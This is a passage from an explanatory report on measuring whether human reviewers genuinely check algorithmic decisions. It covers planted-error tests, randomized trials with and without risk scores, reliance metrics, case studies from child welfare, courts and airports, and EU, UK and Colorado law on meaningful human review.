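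With only 24 people in each group, that gap of about 12 points has a margin of error of roughly 14, so it is not enough to conclude that judging first does harm. But judging first clearly did not solve the problem. This group's first answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, and once the system had deteriorated, they were more accurate than the final answers. These participants had therefore replaced some correct answers with the system's wrong ones.

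Participants also became less confident in their first answers, although those answers had not become significantly worse. Their confidence fell before their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. When asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 of the 48 participants said it had become less reliable.

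Real failures will seldom look like this one. The system broke down within 40 recordings, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so it is hard to say exactly what caused the poor results. The participants had no patient to examine, and more than a third were still students, but a busy clinic adds tiredness and time pressure.

Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the trial gives organisations a reason to plant errors in their own reviewers' work and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. He adds that an organisation that cannot show its reviewers catching errors has no human in the loop at all. This goes too far, since an untested reviewer may be excellent. But an organisation that relies on her as a safeguard has no direct evidence that she is one, and the test would often be cheap.

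### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have planted errors in everyday work for at least two decades. At many of them, a system called threat image projection (TIP) adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. When the security screener flags it, the system notifies her that the threat was fictional. Real threats are so rare that she would otherwise get almost no feedback. If she misses a fictional threat, nobody has to intercept the bag, because the weapon isn't in it.

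Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they can go back to screening.

Earlier studies found that screeners catch roughly 80% to 90% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found a rate of 88% at one European airport. They then asked 51 screeners from that airport to judge 600 of the images. After a correction for how the researchers had chosen the sample, the screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

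The problem was mostly with trays of loose items, where 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% when the system projected the threat into a bag. An airport could put more of its false threats into bags, but Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against leaving trays out altogether, because screeners would then have less reason to look at them closely.

They conclude that the hit rate probably overestimates how many real threats screeners would catch, though they did not measure by how much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners at work, compared with the 12% implied by a hit rate of 88%. The two figures come from different settings, so most of the gap could have other causes.

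TIP is more trustworthy for comparing screeners than for measuring their detection rates. Screeners who do better on it also do better on a certification test of threat detection. If the unrealistic images make the task easier for everyone, the ranking can still be right even though the detection rates are too high.

Baggage screeners search an image themselves rather than judging a proposed decision, as caseworkers do, so TIP measures how well they find threats, not whether they would defer to software that had declared a bag safe. To test for deference, an airport that used such software would need to plant threats in bags the software had cleared.

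### Rare errors are easier to miss

Planting errors makes errors more common, which can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people miss targets much more often when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses in the 2005 study rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

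The effect can be even stronger for very rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts can also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a city hospital. They spread them over nine months so that cancer would not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half of the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during the hospital's ordinary work than in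 the separate session.

If the hospital had tested its radiologists only in the separate session, it would have overestimated how many cancers they catch on an ordinary day. The same concern applies to the other experiments. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of 120 scores, and half of the recommendations in the heart-sound trial were wrong. In the Claude Code test, each person saw only one dangerous command per session, and the catch rate was by far the lowest of the three. Rarity probably contributed to that low rate, but it cannot explain all of the difference, because the tasks and the people were also very different.

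All the research cited here on the prevalence effect concerns people searching images. A caseworker who reads documents may behave differently, although it would be surprising if months of correct proposals had no effect on how hard she looks for a wrong one.

Frequent planting can also help reviewers find more of the real errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. The T was present in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials that always contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it had been, the students found more of the T's in the ordinary trials. They raised few additional false alarms, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 2.2%.

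In a later experiment, participants looked for both T's and O's. The more often the added trials contained a letter, the more participants improved at finding it. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned to look towards shapes like the ones they kept seeing, rather than to search more of the screen. If the benefits office plants only arithmetic mistakes, caseworkers may likewise get better at finding those but no better at noticing a missing medical report.

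Some results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also led them to raise more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that breast screening with planted cases did not detect more cancers than having two people read each image.

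The higher catch rate is misleading if the office plants errors for a week and then stops, because its caseworkers will probably slip back to a lower rate that nobody is measuring. If the office keeps planting similar errors at the same pace, the higher rate reflects how its caseworkers now work, but it applies only to offices that plant errors.

### How many errors to plant

An office that plants 100 errors and sees its caseworkers catch 50 can estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is

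1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098

so the true rate probably lies between 40% and 60%.

It is harder to measure one person that precisely without making errors unnaturally common. Suppose a caseworker handles 1,000 real claims a year, ten of which contain a wrong proposal. The table shows what happens as the office adds planted errors to her work, assuming she catches half of them.

| Planted errors in a year | Share of all proposals she sees that are wrong | Margin of error for her catch rate |
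|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 31 points |
| 20 | 2.9% | 22 points |
| 50 | 5.7% | 14 points |
| 100 | 10.0% | 10 points |

Planting ten errors barely changes a caseworker's normal work, but the result is almost useless for judging her. Planting 100 gives a reasonably precise result, but she then sees wrong proposals ten times as often as before. The office can avoid this tradeoff by planting ten errors in the work of each of ten caseworkers, if it only needs to know their average.

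Pooling also works less well if all ten caseworkers see the same ten errors, because one unusually obvious mistake would count as ten catches. Dong and colleagues had 312 ratings of 26 planted scores in 12 videos. They therefore estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole videos instead of treating every rating as independent.

Detecting a change over time takes still more data. If caseworkers catch 50 of 100 planted errors one year and 40 of 100 the next, the 10-point drop is smaller than its margin of error of about 14 points, so the office could not tell whether they had become worse at catching errors.

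### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

Planted errors can also help the office estimate how many real ones slipped through. Software engineers call the method error seeding. Suppose the office plants 20 errors among a month's proposals. Its caseworkers catch 12 of them, or 60%, and also catch 30 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 30 are 60% of the total:

real errors ≈ 30 / (12/20) = 50

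About 20 real errors would therefore have passed review. The catch rate for planted errors also lets us estimate the software's error rate. If 1,000 real proposals contained 50 errors, that rate would be 5%.

The estimate is rough. With 12 catches out of 20, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which puts the number of real errors between about 38 and 78. The office must also confirm that the 30 overturned proposals were errors. If caseworkers wrongly overturned ten of them, the estimate drops from 50 to about 33.

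A more serious weakness is that the estimate is accurate only if planted and real errors are equally easy to find, and the test results can't show whether they are. If caseworkers catch 60% of the planted errors and 30 real ones, the estimate is that there were 50 real errors and 20 got through. But if they catch only 30% of real errors, there were actually 100, and 70 got through.

*Errors in visual search* gives some reason to expect this problem. It suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so the same person might well find the same target on another day, whereas they miss more of the hard-to-see targets consistently. An office that plants obvious mistakes will mostly measure lapses of attention. Its real errors may include some that its caseworkers would miss every time, perhaps because they don't know a rule, and planting errors undercounts those the most.

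Basing planted errors on real past mistakes helps, but only partly, because the office's records include only the mistakes that somebody eventually found. Those that remain undiscovered cannot serve as models, and they are probably harder to detect.

### What reviewers know and who bears the risk

People behave differently when they know they are being watched. Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which filming participants improved their detection overall, though they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Caseworkers who know a test is under way may read every file twice. They may also start rejecting anything slightly odd, which would raise the false override rate along with the catch rate. This is one more reason to measure both.

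Complete secrecy is hard to defend in a workplace, and it rarely lasts once one caseworker finds out. Airport screeners know that false threats appear all the time, but not in which bags. All nine screeners who discussed the system with Riz à Porta and colleagues said that no computer noise or delay gave the false images away. The benefits office could likewise tell its staff that it plants errors throughout the year, and keep secret only which proposals contain them.

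An agency should be careful about acting on individual results. A caseworker who catches 15 of 20 planted errors and another who catches 12 may be equally good, because differences of that size often arise by chance. Extra training would be a reasonable response to a persistently low score, but it would be unreasonable to dismiss someone over one set of 20.

The test also takes time away from real cases. If the office adds 100 invented claims to a caseworker's 1,000, she has a tenth more work, and real claimants wait longer unless the office hires more staff. Finding out whether review protects claimants may justify the delay or the extra hiring.

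In some settings, planting an error in a live case would be indefensible. If the Spanish police tested an officer by entering a falsely low risk score in a real woman's VioGén file, and neither the officer nor the system for intercepting missed errors caught it, she could lose protection she needed. The police could use copies of closed cases in a separate exercise instead. The officers would know it was an exercise and would probably do better than on an ordinary shift. A poor result would therefore be alarming, but a good one would be only weak evidence that they catch errors in their ordinary work.

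## Comparing decisions made with and without the automated output

A caseworker who approves a planted error may have deferred to the software, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. To find out whether the software's proposal changed her decision, the office needs to know what she would have decided without seeing it.

Suppose the software is wrong about 100 claims. Caseworkers who never see its proposals decide 60 of these claims correctly, while equally able caseworkers who see the proposals decide only 15 correctly. Seeing the wrong proposals has reduced the number of correct decisions by a net 45. The caseworkers may have given up 48 correct answers, for example, but looked again at three other claims and corrected their own mistakes.

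A test with planted errors would show that caseworkers catch 15% of the errors, but not that they decide 60% of the same cases correctly without the output. With both numbers, the office knows that caseworkers would have got 40 of the 85 missed cases wrong anyway, and that they got the other 45 wrong because they saw the output. Training might help with the 40, and the office could address the 45 by changing when or how caseworkers see the proposal.

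This loss alone does not justify hiding the proposals. Suppose the software is right about another 900 claims, and caseworkers decide 630 of those correctly without its help and 860 with it. Showing caseworkers the output then gains 230 correct decisions and loses 45.

### Three ways to make the comparison

In the simplest design, the reviewer records a decision before she sees the output and can change it afterward. This gives the office two decisions from the same person about the same case.

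Another method is to show reviewers the software's proposals for a random half of claims. The two halves will be similar on average, so a difference between the decisions is probably due to seeing the proposals.

Occasionally a software fault makes this comparison possible. The software displays the wrong output for some cases, and someone later works out what it should have displayed. Researchers can then see how reviewers responded to real errors in live work, where introducing errors deliberately might be indefensible.

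| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides before seeing the output | What would this reviewer have decided in this case without the output? | Deciding first changes how she reviews |
| Chance decides whether the output appears | How much does seeing the output change decisions on average? | It does not reveal which decisions changed |
| A fault changes the output | Would reviewers have decided differently if the output had been different? | The fault may affect some kinds of case more than others |

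### Why counting switches is not enough

When reviewers decide before seeing the software's answer, a later switch to that answer can correct a mistake or introduce one, so counting switches alone doesn't show whether the decisions improved. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that separate these cases, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives their definitions.

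Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the reviewer was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which she ends up with the right answer:

RAIR = (wrong at first, AI right, right at the end) / (wrong at first, AI right)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which she keeps the right answer:

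RSR = (right at first, AI wrong, right at the end) / (right at first, AI wrong)

A reviewer who always follows good advice and always resists bad advice has a RAIR and an RSR of 100%. One who adopts every output has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never changes her mind has a RAIR of 0% and an RSR of 100%.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports these measures with the "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. The next table shows why the switch fraction can mislead. Two caseworkers each handle the 1,000 claims from the example above and give the same initial answers but switch on different claims.

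| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, software wrong | 60 | 60 |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong at first, software right | 270 | 270 |
| Switched to the right answer | 230 | 270 |
| Switch fraction | 83% | 83% |
| RAIR | 85% | 100% |
| RSR | 25% | 92% |
| Final agreement rate | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Wrong final decisions | 125 | 45 |

A and B switch equally often and have the same final agreement rate, but A makes almost three times as many wrong decisions. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on that distinction. B does this much better than A.

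RSR differs from the catch rate because it leaves out claims in which the caseworker initially made the same mistake as the software. Caseworker A catches 15 of the software's 100 errors, so her catch rate is 15%. She was initially right about only 60 of those claims, so her RSR is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

Measuring RSR also takes many cases. If the software is wrong about 1% of claims and caseworkers judge 60% of those correctly, 1,000 claims will provide only about six usable cases. Experiments therefore tend to use systems that are wrong much more often than an office would accept.

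### What happens when people decide first

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child welfare workers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. It randomly assigned some teams to have access to the score and others to work without it. Teams with access were told to discuss the report and reach an assessment before opening the score.

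In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. They found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues already reviewing the family.

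When the score differed from their assessment, the workers usually discounted the score, arguing that the software put too much weight on a family's past or couldn't take account of recent events. One team decided against investigating a family with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were old and the county had already looked into them. Workers found scores in the middle of the range uninformative, and one called them "useless". The scores had no statistically significant association with the decisions.

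These teams were clearly not copying the software. The transcripts cannot show whether they were right to resist it. Some of their objections were sound, since the score used no information from the current report. But they were also quick to find reasons to keep a decision they had already made.

Deciding first may encourage this, because a caseworker who then changes her answer has to admit a mistake, perhaps in front of colleagues. The effect is not universal. In the heart-sound trial described earlier, participants who decided first often abandoned correct answers for the system's wrong ones.

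The design also requires a caseworker who normally clicks "approve" without opening the file to open it and give a first answer. Her final decisions in the test may therefore be better than her usual ones. Her first answers could also be worse than her best work if she knows that the software's answer is coming and makes less effort.

An office could limit both problems by asking caseworkers for a first decision on only a random sample of claims. It could then compare those first decisions with the final decisions on the remaining claims, which they reviewed as usual.

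### Hiding the output at random

When someone sued for a debt doesn't respond, the company suing can ask the court for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. Court staff should first check that the request meets the legal requirements, such as evidence of when the debtor last paid. In Los Angeles, they have about four minutes per case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, found that six of 92 sampled requests had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The court had rejected none of the six on those grounds.

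The researchers built an AI assistant that checks seven requirements and cites the passages it relies on. They tested it with 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students saw the assistant's recommendations. Those students judged 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They were also 25.9% faster.

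The gain alone does not prove that the students reviewed the recommendations. The assistant by itself was right about 93% of the time, so students could have got almost the same result by accepting everything it proposed. The assisted students did slightly better than the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The students' decisions when the assistant was wrong are better evidence. Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by taking the cases the assistant got wrong and comparing how many the assisted students corrected with how many the unassisted students got right. This is the same comparison as the one between 15 and 60 in the benefits office. To measure appropriate reliance, they looked for cases in which the assistant was right, the assisted students agreed with it and the unassisted students were wrong.

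Assisted students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes. They relied on wrong recommendations in some cases that unassisted students would have got right, but there were only a few of these per requirement, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed them.

By a rough estimate from the published accuracy figures, the assistant made about 100 mistakes across 204 reviews and seven requirements, and the assisted students gave about 90 wrong answers. If the students missed no more than half of the assistant's mistakes, at least 40 of their wrong answers came from rejecting correct recommendations. They were therefore both correcting the assistant's mistakes and rejecting some of its correct recommendations, which is further evidence that they were not simply copying its output.

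Both reliance measures compare different people, so they are weak evidence about any single case. Suppose the students had ignored the assistant completely and each had an 85% chance of being right. When the assistant was wrong, an assisted student would still have given its answer 15% of the time, and an unassisted student would have been right in 85% of those cases. About 13% of the assistant's mistakes would then look like over-reliance, although nobody had relied on it. Just as many would show the opposite pattern, so the meaningful result is the difference between the two groups' totals, which in this example would be close to zero.

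Court staff might rely on the assistant more than these students did, because they have less than half the time per case and would use the assistant for months instead of one evening. But they also have much more experience finding defects. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

### A trial with one judge

The same design can address part of the selective labels problem, in which nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. In a Wisconsin trial, researchers including the statistician Kosuke Imai randomized whether a judge saw a defendant's risk score and the recommendation based on it. The judge then decided whether to require cash bail, money that a defendant must deposit to go free before trial.

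Suppose the judge handles 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 similar cases with it. Without the score, the judge releases 800 people without cash bail, of whom 120 later miss court or commit an offence and 680 do not. With the score, the judge releases 780, of whom 110 later miss court or commit an offence and 670 do not.

A wrong decision means either releasing someone who then causes trouble or requiring bail from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can count the second group directly. But let N be the total number of people in each set of 1,000 who would behave if released without bail. Random assignment makes N about the same in both sets, so the number of wrong decisions is:

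without the score: 120 + (N − 680) = N − 560

with the score: 110 + (N − 670) = N − 560

The unknown N cancels out when we compare the number of wrong decisions made with and without the score, and in this example the two numbers are equal. The calculation assumes that showing the judge the score affects what defendants do only through the judge's decision.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the actual trial and found that the recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. They also estimated that replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions worse. By contrast, researchers estimated that an algorithm would do better than about 90% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city discussed earlier.

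The trial evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, so its result may reflect that judge more than judges in general. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial in Utah, in which the researchers also had all the information that judges had when they decided.

*Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges were copying the recommendations, seeing them should change many decisions, unless the judges would have reached the same results anyway. The average effect can also be small when individual effects are larger, for example if some judges become stricter after seeing a score and others more lenient.

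### When the output helps without being followed

Seeing an output can also influence people who do not follow it. Grimon and Mills ran a trial with 4,681 children or families reported to a child protection agency. For a random subset, teams of workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate. The teams consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

Children in the group whose workers could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The agency carried out no more investigations overall, and it did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Instead, the workers seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Their notes suggest that because the score summarized the family's history, they had more time to consider recent changes at home.

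An auditor who only checked whether decisions matched the scores would have concluded that the software had little influence. A count of changed decisions could also miss the effect, because the score may have shaped the discussion before the team decided anything. The researchers detected the effect by comparing outcomes with and without access to the scores, using hospital records that did not depend on the agency's own judgement.

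### The Allegheny County glitch

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave workers on its child abuse hotline the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. After a call, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate. The tool predicts how likely each child is to be placed outside the home and how likely someone is to report the child again. It converts the predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to reject it.

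For more than two years, some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zero instead of real information about parts of a family's history. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the problem lasted until February 2019 and that the workers did not know about it. Researchers later calculated what the scores should have been.

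De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 reports from the period up to December 2017. In all of them, workers had seen a score and were free to decide. The table gives their main comparisons.

| What the worker saw | Whether it was correct | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
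| "Mandatory" label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Label shown by mistake | 57% |

Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers screened in those that should have had a higher score about twice as often as the others. A worker who blindly copied the tool would treat reports with the same displayed score the same way, so the workers must have been responding to something other than that score.

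They had spoken to the caller and could still open the county's records, which contained the correct information about the family. The study therefore shows what people can do when they have another way to learn the facts, but it gives no reason to expect the same from a reviewer who sees only a score.

The tool changed which reports workers screened in, though they did not follow it mechanically. Before its launch, they screened in 58% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. The overall share of reports screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the county could investigate only so many families.

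Later investigations suggest that many of the workers' corrections were justified. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody can make the same check for reports that workers rejected.

### What the 2022 revision changed

The 2020 study mostly compared percentages. In their 2022 revision of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used a statistical model that accounted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They also emphasised that the glitch did not affect reports at random. They could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case, so reports with wrong scores differed from those with correct ones.

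Because of this, the glitch can provide evidence against automation bias more easily than evidence for it. If workers had screened in fewer of the reports whose scores were too low, the scores might have misled them, or those reports might have been less serious, and the data could not show which. But if workers treat reports with the same displayed score differently depending on the real risk, they cannot be copying the score.

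In the revised results, among reports with the same correct score, workers had about 70% higher odds of screening a report in if the tool had displayed a score that was too low. The low score is unlikely to have made them more worried. The better explanation is that these families faced risks that even the correct score did not fully capture. Consistent with this, the county was more likely to offer them services or reopen an earlier case.

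The revision also shows that the glitch tested the workers unevenly. In its sample of 10,946 reports, 1,958 should have had the mandatory label but did not. Workers screened these in at about the same rate as reports that correctly had the label, which is good evidence that they avoided errors of omission.

Only 41 reports had the label by mistake. Workers screened these in more often than reports that correctly lacked the label, and the resulting investigations were less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

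That small number also makes the 57% in the earlier study imprecise. If it comes from about 41 reports, its margin of error is around 15 percentage points, so the difference between 57% and 66% could easily be due to chance. The 57% is also higher than the overall rate of 45%, which might mean that the mistaken labels persuaded some workers. We therefore know much more about how these workers handled scores that were too low than about how they handled false alarms.

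De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that experience helped, because many of the workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing these workers with those who started later. They found no evidence that the newer workers were worse at compensating for the glitch, although the newer workers' decisions followed the displayed scores more closely.

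### When the reviewer and the software make the same mistake

If a caseworker decides before seeing the software's answer and the two match, she did not get hers from the software. But they may both be wrong. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of claims, and every claim has only two possible answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on 1% of claims and agree on 82%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every claim and still be wrong on 10%.

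A higher rate of independent agreement can therefore be a warning sign, because the caseworker and the software may use the same incomplete file or apply the same mistaken rule. Software that learns from past decisions can also repeat the errors in them. In Allegheny County, for example, the tool predicts, among other outcomes, whether the county will remove a child from home. If officials have been too quick to remove children from certain families, the tool may rate those families as high-risk, and a worker trained in the same office may agree.

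Deciding first does not protect against such errors, and it may make people more confident in them. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues never saw workers question a score that matched their own assessment. One worker said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good".

Worledge and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility that people and software make different mistakes and can correct each other. An office can check this by having someone re-examine a sample of claims on which the caseworker and the software independently reached the same decision. The re-examiner needs information or expertise that the caseworker and the software lacked, or she may repeat their errors.

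### When there is no agreed right answer

All the measures of reliance require knowing which answers were right. In the default-judgment study, Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students check each case against written guidelines, and treated the majority answer for each requirement as correct. The students spent an average of 14 minutes on a case, more time than the participants or the court's staff had.

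The majority decision of three people is more reliable than one person's decision if they make different mistakes. If each person is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 97.2% of the time. If all three misread the same guideline, the majority will be wrong.

The panel members' independent answers on whether the file proved the date of the last payment matched 88% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Disagreement in 12% of cases is considerable given that the assistant's average benefit was 5.3 points.

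Random mistakes by the panel would usually make the assistant's benefit look smaller, because the panel would mark some correct answers wrong in both groups. Mistakes that the panel shared with the assistant are more worrying. The panel and the assistant broke the requirements into the same smaller questions. If one of those questions was badly framed, both could give the same wrong answer, and students who followed the assistant would get credit for it.

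Child protection is harder still, because even after an investigation, specialists can disagree about whether the family needed one. De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the county's later decision to offer services as a proxy for the right answer, but that decision reflects the views and resources of the same agency. Their corrected scores are not the right answer either, since they are only what the software would have displayed if it had worked properly. Cheng and Chouldechova decided not to judge whether following the score more closely led to better or worse decisions, because they lacked reliable information about maltreatment.

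The hospital records in Grimon and Mills's trial are more independent, but they miss harm that never leads to an admission. For many other decisions, such as whether a post is hateful or a job applicant is promising, no such record exists, and a panel may be the best available standard. Its members should answer before seeing the software's output or the reviewer's decision. The office should also record their disagreements, so that it does not count a reviewer's answer as a clear mistake when a third of the panel agreed with her.

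## What laws and regulators accept as proof of human review

A claimant who suspects that nobody at the benefits office read her file depends on what the law requires the office to prove. She cannot test the office's review herself by planting errors in its queue or hiding the software's proposals from half of its caseworkers.

Laws give organisations different reasons to prove that a review was real. Under EU and UK data protection law, people gain extra rights when a machine alone makes a decision about them, and an organisation with a genuine reviewer avoids the duties that come with those rights. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a duty in itself. Colorado's new law presumes that a score influenced whoever saw it, but the organisation can present evidence that it did not.

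| Law | What must be shown | Who must show it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | A person with the authority and competence to change the decision considered the relevant data | The organisation that decides | Mostly procedural |
| UK data protection law | A human took a meaningful part in the decision | The organisation that decides | Mostly procedural |
| EU AI Act | People can understand, question, override and stop the system | The provider of the system and the organisation using it | Procedural, although the stated aim is an outcome |
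| Colorado | The decision-maker independently reviewed other substantial information | The organisation using the tool | Mostly procedural, but a decision that departed from the output also counts |

### Token review under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Such decisions are allowed when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

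Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines revised in 2018 by the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, a person's click of approval is not enough to take a decision outside the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved and at what stage. These criteria concern the review procedure, and the organisation holds the evidence of whether they are met.

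The guidelines also give an example of token review, in which someone routinely applies automatic profiles without any actual influence on the result. Taken literally, the example would cover even the careful VioGén officer who read the whole file and confirmed a correct score. A better test is whether she would have changed a wrong score, but the guidelines do not explain how to determine that.

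In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown the human role to be much more than symbolic when it locked drivers out of its app over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had investigated the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. But Uber had not explained, among other things, what qualifications the staff had. In a parallel case, the court ordered Uber's competitor Ola to explain the logic behind its drivers' automated fraud scores and earnings profiles.

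The Uber ruling shows how much it matters who must supply the evidence. The drivers won on this point because Uber had given the court too little evidence of a real review. The court did not find that Uber's staff would have confirmed a false accusation, and nobody had tested whether they would.

### When a lender "draws strongly" on a score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

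The court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower would have to seek an explanation from a bank that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not owe her one under Article 22.

According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. Like other agreement rates, this one doesn't show how much the scores changed the decisions. A bank might refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 95 of them on income and debts alone, seeing the scores added a net two refusals. If they would have refused only 60, it added 37.

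A court that inferred strong reliance from the 97% agreement rate alone could therefore treat independent, well-founded agreement as automation. The Court of Justice set no threshold and did not define "draws strongly", so a lender could try to prove that its officers would have made the same decisions without the score. The best evidence would come from hiding the score from officers in a random sample of applications.

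An officer may also follow the score because she knows it is usually right. Her agreement is justified, but she still draws strongly on the score. Treating her decision as automated is less unfair to the lender than it sounds, because Article 22 concerns how a decision was made, not whether it was correct. If 2% of 10,000 refusals are wrong, the right to contest a refusal still matters to the 200 people wrongly refused.

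The test also covers more than rubber-stamping. The same officer may open every file and catch some errors, overruling the score when a payslip contradicts it, but still rely heavily on the score in ordinary cases.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and later rewrote Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

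The Act relaxed the general restriction on automated decisions, except for those that use especially sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An organisation that claims meaningful human involvement avoids these duties, so it has a reason to overstate its review.

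The Act does not set a minimum review time or override rate. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* adds some detail. In one of its examples, a hiring manager skims the red-rated candidates but reviews the others carefully, and the employer cannot rely on her careful reviews to make up for the skimmed ones. An employer with a respectable overall override rate could therefore still fail to show meaningful human involvement.

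### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The company can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to carry out.

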